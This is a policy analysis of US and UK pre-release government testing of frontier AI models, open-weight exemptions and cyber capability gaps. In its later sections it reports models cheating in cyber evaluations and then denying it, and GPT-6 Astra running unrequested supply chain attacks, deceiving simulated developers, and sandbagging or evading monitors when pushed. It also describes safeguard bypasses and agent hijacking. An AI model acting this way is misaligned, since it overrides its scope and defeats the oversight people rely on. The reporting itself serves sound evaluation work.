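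The agreements also cover more subjects. CAISI can test for risks in biosecurity and autonomous behaviour as well as cybersecurity, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. The order leaves decisions on coverage to the NSA, an intelligence agency whose main expertise is in codes and computer networks. The order's section on frontier models gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role, and in August the White House was still settling NIST's part in the evaluations.

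A company can have a testing agreement with CAISI without being covered by the framework. xAI signed an agreement in May, but Ramkumar's sources thought that its parent company, SpaceX, might not have to submit models under the framework. CAISI could still test xAI's models under the agreement. No public description of the agreements excludes open-weight models, so a developer could probably offer one to CAISI before publishing the weights.

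### Four models and the reported definition

Under the definition, it is fairly clear whether three of the four models below are covered. Meta's closed model is harder to classify because it isn't obvious whether it is at the frontier or behind it.

| Model | Closed? | State of the art? | National-security risk? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
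| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Cannot be settled |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No |

Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to the most powerful models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would include GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, which is consistent with this expectation. His statement doesn't prove that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, because a developer can approach the government before it knows whether its model is covered.

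Muse Spark 1.3 belongs to Meta's closed line of models, so whether the framework covers it depends on the two undefined terms. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its models, while the Center for American Progress counts Meta among the companies developing frontier AI. The earlier Muse Spark 1.1 did far worse than its American rivals on Irregular's long hacking tasks, but Meta could not rule out that it had a "high risk" level of cyber ability before safeguards. Version 1.3 may be much better than 1.1 or only slightly better. Either an official or Meta could reasonably conclude that the framework covers it or that it doesn't.

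Nvidia's Nemotron models fall outside the framework, however capable they are, because anyone can download them. A model's release method is hard to judge beforehand, though, because officials have to rely on the developer's plans. It is unclear from the press accounts whether a model counts as closed if the company intends to sell it as a closed service for two months and then publish the weights. It is also unclear whether a company that promised open weights and then changed its mind would have to submit the model late.

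Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is outside the framework for the same reason, and also because the framework covers only American models, by the Journal's account. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. But it claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories, including better results than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the government adopted the rule that WIRED described, it would be hard to apply to K3, because officials would have to decide whether a model that leads in one kind of programming but trails overall has reached the frontier.

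### Other ways to draw the line

A rule for deciding which models are covered could be based on measured capability, the computing power used in training, or the size of the developer. Each could apply to both open and closed models.

Measured capability is closest to what the government cares about, and the order's classified benchmark uses it. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. The result also depends on elicitation, which is how well testers draw out what the model can do. If the threshold were 60 out of 100 hacking tasks, a model might score 50 with basic tools and 70 with better ones, so a developer that wanted to avoid a review would have a reason not to try the better tools.

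Training compute is easier to know in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, all active for every token, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

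A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and officials can apply the rule without access to the model. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods let later models do more with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models over time. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can also be more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Outsiders would have trouble checking the compute figure for Kimi K3 unless Moonshot gave them its training details.

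Several American states take a developer's size into account. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam, in *United States*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A size rule spares start-ups the cost of compliance and targets companies that can afford a testing team. It would clearly include OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. However, size works better for deciding who must keep records than for choosing which models to test, because a small company can produce a dangerous model and a very large one produces many harmless ones.

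It would probably be best to combine a published compute threshold with capability tests. Developers would notify the government of any model above the threshold, and of smaller models that score unusually well on public cyber tests. Officials would then use capability tests, including secret ones, to decide which models need a full review. Under this arrangement, Meta would have known whether to notify the government of Muse Spark 1.3, even if the decision on a full review still depended on a classified score. It would help much less with Kimi K3, because a voluntary American scheme cannot make a Chinese developer hand over a model before release.

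## Whether open-weight models should be tested before release

The August 2026 framework exempts open-weight models from review before release. Supporters of the exemption think review would slow useful work and never reach the Chinese developers that matter most. Critics want governments to test every sufficiently capable model while its developer can still change it. Others would rely on tests after release, or reward companies for publishing weights that outside evaluators have checked. Whether open models need testing before release depends partly on how far they trail closed ones in dangerous skills, because a government that tests closed models early can use the time before open models catch up to prepare for them.

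### The case for exemption

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in Las Vegas in August that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished with it. The Straits Times also reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks open-weight models are good for the long-term development of AI and help strengthen its security.

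The security argument is that anyone with the weights can look for faults, so a published model gets far more scrutiny than a small government office could give it. Some safety research also requires the weights, including work by one of UK AISI's own teams, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Defenders sometimes need open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, Hugging Face staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

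However, finding a fault in a published model is much less useful than finding one in ordinary software. A software company can send out a fix that makes users safer once they install it. A developer can publish corrected weights too, but an attacker will keep the old copy. If a model were reviewed for a month before release, anyone could still examine it afterwards, and Hugging Face could still use it.

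Review would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. Under the custody rules reported for closed models, a start-up might have to lock away its only product for a month. A high capability threshold would address much of this problem, since few small companies build models near the frontier, and Amazon and Nvidia can handle the delay. Cairncross objected to regulation, but the framework is voluntary, so his objection doesn't explain why it should cover OpenAI's closed models and exclude a company that wants a review before publishing weights.

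The argument about China is harder to answer. If American open models had to wait for a review while Chinese ones did not, some users would probably choose the Chinese ones. Chinese developers have little reason to seek Washington's favour. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that "this was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," which are models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

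Exempting open-weight models has a similar problem, because only closed American models would then face review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that an exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August also feared "opaque, case-by-case restrictions while Chinese alternatives appear cheaper", as quoted in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. They wanted a law making testing permanent for the most advanced American models. Washington also has leverage over Amazon, so its lack of leverage over Moonshot is a poor reason not to test Amazon's open models.

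### The case for testing every model above a threshold

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. In September, Anthropic's researchers published the most detailed evidence for his position. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system, without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors".

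UK AISI argues that openly releasing a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model once it has published the weights. This means only a test before release can affect whether the public gets the model.

Anthropic sells closed models, so its researchers have an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the claim about the model's abilities.

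A better reply is that a test may change very little. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, and Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards easily. A government review could end the same way if the developer remained free to ignore it.

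Giving the government power to block a release would solve this for American developers, but it would take a new law and still wouldn't bind Z.ai. It would also achieve less each time a more capable open model was released. Blocking an American model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would protect almost nobody, because attackers can download GLM-5.3. Review before release is most useful for the first open model that goes well beyond what is already available.

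### The case for testing after release

CAISI and UK AISI already test open models after release. They can examine the same weights that an attacker would use, and Chinese developers can't refuse the testing. CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the model came out. Private firms can test the model too, so one tester's mistakes are easier to notice.

The weakness of testing a model only after release is that attackers can start on the same day as testers. In November Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). This was a controlled test, and nobody attacked real Firefox users. But the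 weights had been due out at the end of August, so anyone who thought of the same method could have used it for weeks before Epoch published.

Some developers announce a model before they publish its weights, which gives testers a short time to examine it. Z.ai waited two weeks. When UK AISI wrote its July study, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights at the end of that month. If the developer offers the model as a service in the meantime, a government can test it through an ordinary account. But the developer decides how long to wait, and can publish the weights as soon as it announces the model.

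### The case for tying open releases to outside evaluation

Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' outputs. The Manhattan Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations".

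The Institute's main concern is competition with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones accounted for 36.5%. American companies publish weights irregularly, so a business can't plan around the next release. The Institute also argues that open models can be reasonably secure if the developer takes care. In a 2025 CAISI evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss did at least as well as every DeepSeek model at resisting *hijacking*, in which an outsider plants instructions that take over an AI agent.

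The proposal's great advantage is that it gives companies a reason to accept evaluation before release without forcing them to. But the Institute acknowledges that few models are suitable. They have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to competitors who want to copy the company's best work. A model that beats GLM-5.3 at programming will probably be good at hacking too, because the two require many of the same skills.

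A fixed schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators. Suppose a company must publish a model by June to keep its legal protection, and the evaluators find a serious danger in May. The company would have a strong reason to dispute the finding. Letting it keep the protection when a model fails the test would remove most of that pressure, although a company that preferred not to publish might then welcome a failing result.

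### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

UK AISI's July study is the most careful public measurement of the gap between open and closed models. UK AISI compared each open model with the closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates. The best recent open models trailed by 4 to 7 months on this measure. UK AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal evaluations of open models released between January and September 2025.

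The four-month figure comes from a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. UK AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

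The 7-month figure comes from a much longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was probably more than seven months. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open model, which is the right one for judging danger because attackers can choose which model to download.

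CAISI separately compared the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which also gives a gap of four months, so the lower figure is fairly reliable for GLM-5.2. The apparent narrowing since 2025 is less certain because it is based on two recent open models and on earlier results that UK AISI has described only briefly. There are also only eight expert tasks, so always solving one of them instead of always failing it raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

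UK AISI named other limits. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders, and a model that stalled halfway might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. UK AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

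Kimi K3 came next, and it did much better at long attacks than at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in Chrome's engine for running web pages' code. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, which gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases. K3 never gained full control.

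### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate in October was 6 to 7 months, which looks larger than UK AISI's. Epoch's estimate comes from an index that combines scores on several cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. They cautioned that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

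Most of the difference comes from when Epoch stopped counting. It counted from March and April to October, when it published, which gives six to seven months. Counting to the end of August, when Z.ai had planned to release the weights, gives only four to five months, which is close to UK AISI's result. The gap grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, then drops suddenly. The gap on the day of release is therefore a better measure of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a given skill.

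*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a general index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, though the model had not changed. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. These figures measure general ability, so they don't show how well either model can hack.

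The type of test matters even more. Vals AI, a model evaluation company, tested several models on two simulated corporate networks in November. An OpenAI model available only to approved security partners completed 81% of the goals on average, DeepSeek 73%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 63.2%, Kimi K3 37.6% and GLM-5.3 Flash 20%, according to K-News' Russian-language report *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026).

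OpenAI's model scored eight percentage points higher than DeepSeek's on average, but the test doesn't show how many weeks or months that gap represents. DeepSeek's model was well behind in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. OpenAI's achieved 27 of the 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek's 21 (68%), according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. If the averages give both scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek's model scored about 78% in the easier one and OpenAI's about 75%, so DeepSeek had caught up on that attack.

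News reports often call OpenAI's model "Daybreak", after the restricted programme that provides it. Mediafax identified the model as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI announced a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, so the comparison probably understates what OpenAI's approved partners can use. K-News reported warnings that closed developers may have trained stronger models without telling anyone.

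Vals AI also tested the models on CyberBench, an easier set of tasks, where Kimi K3 scored 75.2% and GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0%. On the simulated networks, K3 scored less than half as much as OpenAI's model. Someone who saw only the CyberBench results would conclude that the gap between them had nearly closed.

Training on public tests can inflate scores too. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests of various abilities and found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. But training on public tests can't explain every good result. The security firm A Security built new practice websites for a test in November, so no model could have seen them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws, more than any of the five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery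 New Test* reported that those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test included no Anthropic models.

A model can also be strong in general and weak at hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far behind on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggested that K3 may have learned plenty of programming but very little about exploits from Claude's answers, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is a conjecture, but it would fit American officials' claims that Moonshot trained K3 on those answers. If it's right, the gap in hacking could close quickly once an open developer trains for that skill directly. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, according to Axios.

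The gap in months between open-weight and closed models matters less than it seems, because open-weight models can be much cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. At that rate, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker with a cheap model can afford many attempts, although repeated failures on a real network might alert its defenders.

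| Source | What the test measured | Open model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months behind at release |
| AISI | Long attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months behind at release |
| Mantell and Stewart | Index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind in October; about 4 to 5 at release |
| K-News | Vals AI's two simulated networks | DeepSeek | 73%, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted model |
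| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days behind at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days behind at release |

Four to seven months is still a reasonable estimate of the gap in hacking ability when a leading open model comes out, though it could be shorter for simple attacks and longer for the hardest ones. None of these tests measured the gap in biology or chemistry, and UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

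### How much warning a review of closed models gives

The government's warning time before an open model matches a closed one is the length of the closed model's pre-release review plus the gap between the two releases. Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model on 1 March 2027 and gives the government access 30 days earlier, on 30 January. If an open model with the same capabilities follows four months after the closed one, on 1 July, the government has had five months' warning. If it follows after seven months, on 1 October, the government has had eight.

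Testing takes some of that time. CAISI's 22 days for GLM-5.2 is a useful guide, although testing a closed model may take longer because the testers have to arrange access.

| Gap between closed and open release | Open model arrives | Warning from first access | Left after 22 days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 March | 30 days | 8 days |
| 2 months | 1 May | 91 days | 69 days |
| 4 months | 1 July | 152 days | 130 days |
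| 7 months | 1 October | 244 days | 222 days |

If the gap were two months, the government would have about three months' warning instead of five to eight. A hospital that updates its systems every three months might not complete one round of updates in the 69 days left after testing. The 30-day review would also matter more, because it would provide a third of the warning time, compared with a fifth when the gap is four months.

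A two-month gap between closed and open-weight models is realistic. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to that in general ability. Lawfare described a similar case in hacking from early 2026, when an independent evaluation found that Kimi 2.5, released in late January, was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models from late November and mid-December. It was worse than they were at finding and exploiting new flaws.

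The warning is useful only if defenders get it and have time to act. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Tests under the August framework are classified, so officials aren't allowed to describe the danger to a hospital that needs to prepare for it. They could still give the hospital practical advice, such as which kinds of system to update first, without revealing what the model did in the test.

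The calculation also assumes that the developer agrees to a review and allows the full 30 days. The warning is longer if trusted partners get the model before the public, because the review happens before the partners get access. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to everyone on 13 October, a gap that would add 13 days to the warning.

More importantly, testing closed models gives warning only if a closed model reaches the dangerous skill first and the testers notice. The Vals result on the easier network suggests that an open model could get there first for some attacks. Outsiders might not expect it, because developers may have better models than they have released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that Chinese companies might privately have models that are "really, really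 good".

The newest closed models offer a way to check the July study's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. In December UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the attack easier than UK AISI had intended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so the estimate implies that an open model with the same ability would appear between January and April 2027. If one appears much earlier, governments should assume they have less time than the study suggested.

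### What the gap implies for the exemption

It is reasonable to exempt many open models, including some large ones, from testing before release because they trail the leading models by several months. When Amazon published Ergo in December, it was about as capable overall as Claude Fable 5 from June, and people had already been able to download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro for four weeks. Unless Ergo was unusually good at hacking or biology, withholding it would have denied attackers very little.

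The exemption is much harder to defend for a model that would be clearly better at something dangerous than any existing open model. Governments may have had little warning of what it can do, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. Under a sensible rule, developers would offer only such models for review before publishing the weights. Most small companies would never have to do this. The rule would depend on developers testing their own models honestly, so officials would need to run their own tests after release and ask developers about any large difference in the results.

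This rule would cover Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, but not Moonshot or Z.ai unless they chose to take part. Governments would still have to test Chinese models after release, and could start with the skills that worried them most in the closed models.

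## Arranging the test of a closed model

A government that wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's help at every step. The two sides sign an agreement, choose a version of the model, and decide how much of it the testers can see and for how long. The testers then run the tests and report back. UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026 are the best public example of what can be learned this way, because the institute published both its results and a long list of caveats.

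### What the agreement settles

CAISI's agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. Under them, CAISI can get versions of a model with reduced safeguards, test in classified settings and bring in evaluators from other agencies, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI said the agreements were flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI, which probably means CAISI and the developer settle many details test by test.

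CAISI has not published the agreements themselves, so outsiders don't know how many days of access a developer promises, which models are covered, or how deeply testers may examine them. They don't know who can publish the results, whether CAISI can pass them to an agency that is in a dispute with the company, or who pays if a test damages someone else's systems. They also don't know what changed when CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

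The government gets an early look at what a model can do, and the developer gets expert attackers it doesn't have to hire. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

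Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, but the team attacked the released version. Customers were probably already using the product when CAISI found the flaws.

If a developer declines government testing, the government can still test its model after release through an ordinary account. The developer loses the chance to hear about problems first and to explain an odd result before officials act on it. It may also find it harder to convince customers and regulators that its model is safe. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, so a signatory that turns down a government tester may still need to give access to a private one. The political risk in Washington is harder to estimate because nobody outside the government knows how it would treat a refusal.

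### Choosing the model and the version

In its first year, UK AISI focused on models likely to match or beat the best available. Arranging a test also means choosing a version of the model, because a developer saves many checkpoints during training and may still be changing the model when testing starts.

UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much results can depend on the version tested. An early checkpoint completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one completed it in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten,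 so it probably was better. A government that had tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

The tested version of a model can look more dangerous than the released one if the released one has stricter safeguards. After UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter limits and that users had to pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report that relayed the Guardian's reporting.

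Both kinds of mismatch are easy to miss when the two versions have the same name. A report that names the model but doesn't identify the checkpoint or list which safeguards were on is a warning sign. Testers can check for a mismatch by asking the developer what changed after the test and repeating a few tasks on the final version.

### How much access the testers get

Testers might get anything from a customer account to the model's weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three types. With *black-box* access, testers send requests and read the answers. *Grey-box* access also lets them see some of the model's internal calculations, and *white-box* access lets them examine everything and train the model further. The first four rows of the table are black-box access, and the last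 two are white-box.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | What a customer can get the model to do | What it could do if it didn't refuse |
| Raised limits | How often it succeeds, even at long tasks | What it could do if it didn't refuse |
| Reduced-safeguard version | What it can do with fewer refusals | How much of this a customer could get |
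| Visible reasoning | Often, why it failed | That it hid nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Whether extra training brings out a skill | That better training wouldn't bring out more |
| Weights | How it works internally | That it has no undiscovered dangerous skill |

Success is more informative than failure at every level. Completing a task proves that a model has the ability, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have lacked the access they needed to bring it out.

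Testers with an ordinary customer account can check whether the public service's safeguards stop dangerous requests. They can't reliably measure what the model could do without those safeguards, and request limits may leave them with too few attempts for a statistically sound result.

**Raised limits.** Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack once in 20 attempts on average. Testers limited to 10 attempts have a 60% chance of never seeing a success. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. The length of each attempt matters too. UK AISI and Irregular found that evaluators need to give recent models large computing budgets to understand their hacking ability. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

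**Reduced-safeguard version.** Switching off the filters around a model leaves its trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether it could be talked into giving forbidden hacking help. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability therefore need to ask whether the developer has removed the trained refusals as well as the filters.

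**Visible reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help testers tell whether a model refused, misunderstood the task or didn't know how to do it. However, this reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught. This doesn't mean that Astra does so unprompted.

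A developer can also share *log-probabilities*, a form of grey-box access that shows how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. If a model had a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, testers could read that from a single request instead of estimating it by asking the question 100 times. The drawback for the developer is that someone can use the same numbers to work out details of the model's size and design.

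Testers can fine-tune the model on examples of a task and see whether its score rises. A large rise after a little training suggests that the model already had most of the skill. This works well for investigating a model that seems to be scoring below its ability, but poorly chosen examples could fail to reveal the skill. Testers can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service without receiving its weights.

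**Weights.** Testers who can see a model's internal calculations can attack it more effectively than testers who can only send it requests. Testers who have the weights can also run the model on machines the developer doesn't monitor, and repeat the test after the developer has withdrawn the model from sale. A developer that won't hand over its weights could offer a controlled interface that lets testers examine the calculations without copying the weights.

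Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal technical information for a minor update or a low-risk model. They reserve white-box access mainly for models with a sudden jump in ability, or for when the release decision depends on the result. This is sensible because deeper access takes more of the developer's staff time and exposes more of its secrets. Temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each tester did would reduce the risk of a leak.

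The testers also need information about the model. If a developer shares its own test results and explains its safeguards, the testers can look for what its staff missed and check whether the company tested an ordinary version of the model or one specially trained for the task.

### Fixing the dates, running the tests and reporting back

Outside evaluators' access before release can range from none to more than 20 working days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The August 2026 framework allows up to 30 days.

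A week leaves little time for long hacking tests. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete UK AISI's hardest simulated attack. Testers can run a dozen attempts at once, but if they start on Monday morning and discover on Wednesday that they set up the network wrongly, they have time for only one more round before a Friday evening deadline, and none to try better tools afterwards. Late access causes a similar problem even when the testers have enough days, because the developer may have already fixed the launch date.

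When testers had only a short time with a model, their report often shows it. They may have made only a few attempts at each task, used the same standard tools for every model, or called the results preliminary. If they published the test dates, a reader can also compare them with the release date. Evidence of a dangerous capability is no less valid because the test was short, but a reassuring result is much weaker.

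During the test, someone has to read what the model did, because a model that steals the answer from the scoring system may get full marks without having the skill the test was meant to measure. UK AISI reported in July that every model it tested had sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often denied it when the testers asked.

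The testers then return their findings to the developer, ideally with the full record of each run. To repeat a result, the developer needs to know which version the testers used, which safeguards were off, what tools and computing budget the model had, and how many attempts failed. In a classified test, the engineers who could fix a problem may lack the clearance to read about it, so the two sides should agree beforehand on what the testers can tell those engineers.

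### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. UK AISI had tested Astra before the release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI designed these filters to block this kind of activity.

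In September, UK AISI described a test of whether Astra would stay within its instructions. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and watched whether it attacked anything outside the permitted area. Astra completed an unrequested *supply chain attack* (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented people to deceive software developers, though all of the targets were simulated.

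Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

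In OpenAI's own tests, the two models had ranked the other way round. OpenAI gave them extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut in the surrounding systems, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this covered only two planted targets in an unusual exercise, and UK AISI's results suggest it was right to be cautious. The disagreement is also a good argument for outside testing, because anyone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was the safer model in this respect.

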